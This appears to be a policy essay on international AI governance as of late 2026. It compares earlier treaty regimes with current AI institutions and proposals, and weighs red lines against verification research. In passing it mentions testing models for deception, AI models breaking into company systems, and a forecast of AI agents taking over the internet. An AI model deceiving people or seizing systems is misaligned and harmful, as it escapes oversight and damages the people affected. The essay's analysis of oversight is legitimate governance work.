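All of these regimes except the biological weapons regime have someone who checks compliance. Only the climate regime has an international science body that belongs to a separate organisation from the checkers. In the chemical weapons and ozone regimes, the scientific advisers and the checkers are in separate organs under the same member states. The test-ban and aviation regimes rely mainly on national research and have no comparable international science body.

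The main science bodies in the climate, chemical and ozone regimes (the IPCC, the Advisory Board and the panels) all assess existing research. None of the six regimes has an international laboratory that does new research for a separate international inspectorate. The nearest precedent is still the work that Euratom's research centre does for the IAEA. The number of cases with separate science and auditing bodies depends somewhat on definitions. If the ozone panels and the Implementation Committee are treated as separate institutions, there are two such cases out of five, but both science bodies still assess existing research.

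Five cases would be very few even if they all pointed the same way. If five randomly chosen regimes had all worked well, the true failure rate for regimes of that kind could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

at the usual 95% confidence level. And these regimes are far from a random sample. Governments chose each design to suit the problem and what they could agree on, and the same circumstances affected the results. The ozone and climate regimes both keep scientific assessment apart from compliance, but production of CFCs has almost ended while global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record in 2024. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas nearly every industry burns fossil fuels. That probably explains much more of the difference than the position of the scientists does.

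## Today's AI institutions and the dispute over which body to build first

AI governance in December 2026 looks more like the biological weapons regime than the chemical or nuclear ones. Governments have a scientific panel to advise them and a network for comparing tests, but no international body checks whether states keep their promises about AI. National institutes, companies and the EU do most of the work that a research body and an auditing agency would do.

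### National institutes and their powers

The British institute grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, governments and leading developers agreed there to test models before and after release, with a role for governments where national security or serious harm was at stake. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests models, studies how they fail and pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The government set it up without legal power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer, so it has depended on developers' cooperation for its research and its tests.

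The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes agreements under which CAISI tests those companies' models in classified environments. The agreements also cover research on AI security, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar agreements since 2024. Tom's Hardware reported in May that every major American frontier developer was taking part voluntarily and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

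CAISI can't block a release, but its parent department has found a way to do so. After the export-control order of June 2026, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its most powerful models without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Also after the order, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. A developer that refuses to share its next model with CAISI therefore has some reason to worry about what the rest of the department might do. This gives American testers more leverage than British ones, but that leverage is unpredictable because no developer knows which test result would lead to an order.

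CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Removing him avoided one conflict of interest, but a rule against hiring people who have worked for AI companies would exclude many of those who know frontier models best.

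The EU's regulator has a legal right of access that the British and American institutes lack. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to test the model and report serious incidents. From 2 August 2026, the act lets the European Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, is the closest thing to an auditing agency that operates across borders, although it audits companies, not states. The office must also encourage AI innovation in Europe, and it belongs to the department that promotes European computing infrastructure. Euratom's inspectors similarly work alongside the officials who plan for nuclear power.

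### What has an international home

The national institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024, where ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together on the science of AI safety (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). The institutes formed the network that November and dropped "safety" from its name a year later. Members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network can't compel them to test a model or publish a result. China did not join at the start.

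The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is open to experts from every region. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with China and Russia voting in favour and the United States against. The panel first met in March. Like the IPCC, it only assesses existing research. In a November brief on helping countries build AI expertise, the panel noted the value of testing models in local languages, where they often perform worse and can be less safe (allAfrica, 2026).

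According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence, while the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives each of them a voice. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. Guterres said 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The Dialogue has therefore at least brought in governments that the institutes' network leaves out.

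The EU has several projects that people describe as a "CERN for AI", but none of them is an international safety laboratory. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €20 billion for very large computing centres and compared the partnership behind them to a CERN for AI. The partnership was meant to let European companies and scientists train large models. A second project, RAISE, began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. It pools computing power, data and funding for researchers, and part of it supports work on safe frontier AI. That budget could pay for useful experiments, but the Centre for Future Generations wants about 300 times as much for the first three years of its proposed laboratory.

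| Function | International home in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing existing research | UN scientific panel | Access to developers' secrets |
| Comparing test methods | Network of institutes | China and most other countries |
| New safety research | None; national institutes, companies and universities do it | A shared laboratory or budget |
| Setting standards | Partly ISO and IEC | Agreed limits on dangerous abilities |
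| Auditing developers | None worldwide; the EU's AI Office for models on the European market | A right of access elsewhere |
| Verifying that states comply | None | Both an agreement and an inspectorate |
| Responding to violations | None dedicated to AI | Agreed penalties |

The network has a harder job than the panel because its members have to discuss tests that developers would like to see in advance. No international body yet does the work that would require governments to give foreigners access to data centres.

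### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the most detailed political proposal of 2026. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates stockbrokers under government supervision. Axios reports that he wants a majority of the new body's board to be independent.

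The body would work as follows:

1. It would choose a set of benchmarks and call any model that scores above certain thresholds "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin.
2. Developers would voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on security questions.
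4. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the American market.

The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. At first it would consult the developers when writing them, and later it would write secret tests of its own. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew.

Under Hassabis's plan, one organisation, funded mostly by the developers, would thus write the pathogen test, run it and decide on the result. He hopes that third-party auditors would help. Defining frontier models by benchmark scores avoids the problem that compute thresholds weaken as algorithms improve. But it would suit an international inspectorate badly, because satellites can't detect benchmark scores and a developer learns whether the rule applies only after training the model.

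Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept a FINRA-like body in principle but want to divide its work differently. Neutral funders would pay for specifications defining "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organisation RAND together with a civil-rights group, would run the evaluations. The paper compares evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies whose customers paid for the ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

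This would deal with the conflict of interest more precisely than a split between research and auditing. A developer could pay for the secure computers on which the pathogen test runs without influencing the passing score. But three organisations would have to share a very small pool of experts, and Nguyen and colleagues call talent the scarcest resource. They also want developers to commit both money and model access for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

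Other critics doubted that an industry-funded regulator would be strict. Kahn cites a consultancy's finding that FINRA labelled no brokerage high-risk in the first year it could, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. The consultancy advises securities litigators, so it is hardly neutral. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the safety nonprofit LawZero, wanted a clear path from voluntary to mandatory rules and independent audits of whether companies met them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing outside White House control.

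None of these objections decided the matter. According to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean news report citing The Wall Street Journal, the heads of Nvidia, SpaceX and Meta each met President Trump to oppose the body, fearing it would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government did not pursue the plan afterwards. Elon Musk of SpaceX had called the plan "a thoughtful framework overall" in July. An international standards body could meet the same resistance from states whose companies trail in AI, because most of the experts available to write its tests would have trained at the leading companies.

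On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*). Two weeks later he and the heads of several leading companies signed a voluntary accord in which each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord allows for later legislation. Until then, an auditor would check whether a company's own controls were working, which would give a rival state little basis for deciding whether to trust the company.

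### Three calls for international action

On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission proposed an international institution in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

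The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to each other and make sure every region has scientific expertise. They also said UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

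This institution would be closer to an auditing agency than to a research body, but the wording is ambiguous, since "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing a manual for national inspectors. Research would apparently remain with national institutions. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions given the urgency.

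Governments and developers both joined the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations. By the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, with the UK and Japan among the additions. French President Emmanuel Macron said two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica. Both early lists included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Meta, the United States or China.

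Under the declaration, governments, researchers and developers would build a common framework for evaluation, and the network of institutes would help make results comparable. National authorities would oversee whether developers met safety standards, with help from independent evaluators. Signatories also promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for things like test protocols. The plan includes no joint laboratory or international inspectorate. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories would only explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help.

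The two governments' copies also differ in their lists of subjects that urgently need results. Both include transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the Dutch copy includes verification, the subject that would matter most to an auditing agency. The difference may be just an editing mistake, since the Canadian page said the statement was still being updated.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise apply the rules. He did not say whether the overseers should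 belong to a new agency. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to develop the framework.

The summit also asked for regional pools of computing power, so that poorer countries could build and test AI themselves. These countries are bargaining much as the IAEA's poorer members do. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said small states should buy a foreign model only if they can cut it off in an emergency.

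| Offer | Who would research and write tests | Who would check compliance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body (Hassabis) | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The same body, with third-party auditors | Voluntary, then a condition of entering the US market |
| White House accord (Rugaber and colleagues) | Not assigned | External auditors and company boards | Voluntary |
| Leaders' call (President of the Republic of Finland) | National and regional institutions | Independent evaluators; perhaps a new international institution | Political appeal |
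| Paris Call (Dutch government) | Institutes, researchers and developers together | National authorities and independent evaluators | Political commitment |
| UN framework (allAfrica) | UN panel assesses; common testing methods still to come | Independent overseers, not yet specified | Up to UN members |

Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in signatories' markets. This would give the declaration force and could reach American and Chinese developers whose governments had not signed. As Kahn points out in discussing Hassabis's plan, this approach would not reach models that governments build for their own militaries, because those models never need to enter a foreign market.

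### Chinese and Russian views

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and has promoted it since. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should develop AI through global collaboration and that no single country should dominate. He offered Chinese technology and training to developing countries, according to Kahn. This resembles the IAEA's technical cooperation much more than its safeguards.

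Premier Li Qiang has said that AI development needs a red line that nobody may cross. Chinese scientists have helped design verification research, at the Venice dialogue and with Western colleagues in work on US–China verification. China may therefore be open to some checking, though probably not by an agency that begins as a group of American allies or that ties compliance to American chip exports. It would more easily accept a UN body.

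Russia has shown less interest in binding rules. When the Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023, the Russian representative doubted that the Council was the right forum and said the necessary expert discussion could take several years. Russia was also one of three countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024. In 2025, however, it joined the other BRICS countries in supporting a central role for the UN in AI governance.

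The Russian remark illustrates a risk of putting research first. The claim that "the science isn't ready" is sometimes true, but it can also be a polite way to refuse. A research programme with a deadline and public trials would make it easier to tell whether the claim is true or an excuse.

### The argument for red lines and an agency first

Some campaigners want governments to agree now on things that AI developers must never do, and then create an agency to check compliance. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) asked for such an international agreement by the end of 2026. In early December, governments were still discussing whether to negotiate one.

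Some supporters of this order think a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. They argue that the label covers several projects, none of which is both realistic and very useful for safety. Merging the leading developers into one international project, while everyone else paused, might make AI much safer, but the companies and their governments would be very unlikely to agree. A new public laboratory is politically possible, especially in Europe, but without a pause it would probably be two or three generations behind the companies. A research centre that leaves the companies alone would not change their incentives.

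The objection to a catch-up laboratory is fairly strong, though the gap may be smaller than expected. Kahn reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that almost equalled the best American ones, much sooner than many people had expected. A well-funded public laboratory might also get close. But if researchers can use good models anyway, a safety institute has less need to spend tens of billions of euros training its own.

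The case for putting red lines first is that a catastrophe could happen within months or a few years, so governments should start with whatever reduces the danger soonest. It also rests on the premise that the main bottleneck is political will and enforcement, not a lack of research.

The premise about time has decent support. AI models broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026. In September, Boak reports, Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models that no government controls could have dangerous cyber abilities and pose even graver biological and nuclear threats. Both forecasts come from people who run AI companies, and they could easily be wrong. Still, a government doesn't need to be sure of them to think that waiting five years is a bad idea.

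But urgency is an argument against creating a new agency as well as a new laboratory. Governments took about three years and seven months to get from Eisenhower's proposal to a working Statute for the IAEA, while the American export-control order, though clumsy, took effect overnight. If Amodei is right about the next year, the useful measures are testing before release, protection for whistleblowers, and orders to stop a dangerous deployment, because existing authorities can take them.

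The premise about political will fits much of what happened in 2026. Hassabis's plan failed because of lobbying and the president's opposition, and neither had much to do with the quality of the tests. The United States and China were absent from both lists of signatories to the Paris Call, which asked for very little verification, so better sensors alone would not have led them to sign.

Even so, the premise treats all research alike. More alignment research may do little to bring about a treaty, but research on inspection can affect political will, because states have good reason to hesitate over a limit on training if they can't tell whether a rival is obeying it. Nguyen and colleagues also say that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and that point-in-time certificates are unsuitable for models that keep changing. A red line such as "no model may help a novice make a pathogen"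 needs a test that rival states accept, or they will dispute the results.

Advocates of red lines also appeal to history, but the record is mixed. The IAEA's Statute came into force in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, yet advocates cite the two as an example of a red line followed by an institution. The EU's AI Act fits that order better, since the AI Office and outside experts worked out many details after the political agreement of December 2023. The Montreal Protocol also partly supports the advocates' case, because governments strengthened its controls over time. But scientists had been studying the threat to the ozone layer for more than a decade before governments agreed on the protocol.

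### The argument for preparing verification first

Few people argue that all auditing should wait for research. Even Nguyen and colleagues, who are among the clearest about how immature the science is, would start testing now and call the early results provisional. They would certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test score.

The closest thing to a popular demand for research first is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask for a pause. They argue that no company or country can slow the field down alone, so everyone needs a way to do it together.

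The best historical evidence for this view comes from nuclear testing. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which set a red line by banning underground tests above 150 kilotons. The treaty did not come into force for 16 years, largely because American governments doubted they could verify compliance. American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the officials were overestimating the size of the explosions because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves unusually well.

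In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December. The experiment was useful because it addressed a specific dispute that had held up ratification. Relations between the two countries had also improved greatly, so the experiment doesn't fully explain the agreement. Both sides had promised to respect the treaty's limit in the meantime, which suggests that a red line can do some good before anyone can verify it properly.

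Joint research may also build trust between the people who would later run an inspection system, as it seems to have done among the Geneva seismologists, but it does not bind their governments. CERN worked with Soviet and Russian scientists for decades, yet it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. A research programme that depends on good relations may stop when rivals most need to check on each other.

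A more practical advantage of research is that it can start with fewer countries. An auditing agency without the United States and China would have few frontier developers to inspect, unless its members made inspection a condition of market access. But the 21 countries that signed the September call could pay for sensors, attack teams and rehearsed inspections without other countries' agreement. Britain and Norway once practised inspecting an imaginary warhead together. In November 2026 they agreed to cooperate more closely on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A similar exercise with an AI data centre would suit them well.

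### How much the order matters

Two assumptions allow a rough estimate of what is at stake in the choice. The first is that a new agency would take about 3.6 years to set up, as the IAEA did, and could then count chips, visit sites and interview staff. The second is that verifying what data centres compute would take five years of serious research, as Harack and colleagues estimated.

| Order | Basic inspections start | Inspectors can verify computations |
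|---|---|---|
| Agency first, then research | After 3.6 years | After 8.6 years |
| Research first, then agency | After 8.6 years | After 8.6 years |
| Both at once | After 3.6 years | After 5 years |

On these assumptions, starting with the agency is better than starting with the research, because simple inspections don't require new science. Doing both at once is better still. The extra cost would probably be modest, since instruments and trials are much cheaper than a frontier laboratory, and the two efforts would need mostly different staff, with diplomats setting up the agency and hardware engineers doing the research.

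The result depends on whether states are willing to create the agency before the methods exist. If they behave as the United States did over the test ban, the agency-first row is too optimistic, and everything else has to wait for the research. If they refuse regardless of what the methods can do, the research will produce good instruments that nobody uses for a while. That would be a fairly small mistake, less serious than negotiating a treaty for several years and then finding that nobody can verify it.

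The calculation is about research for inspection. It gives little support for building a joint frontier-model laboratory first, because such a laboratory would need far more money and computing power.
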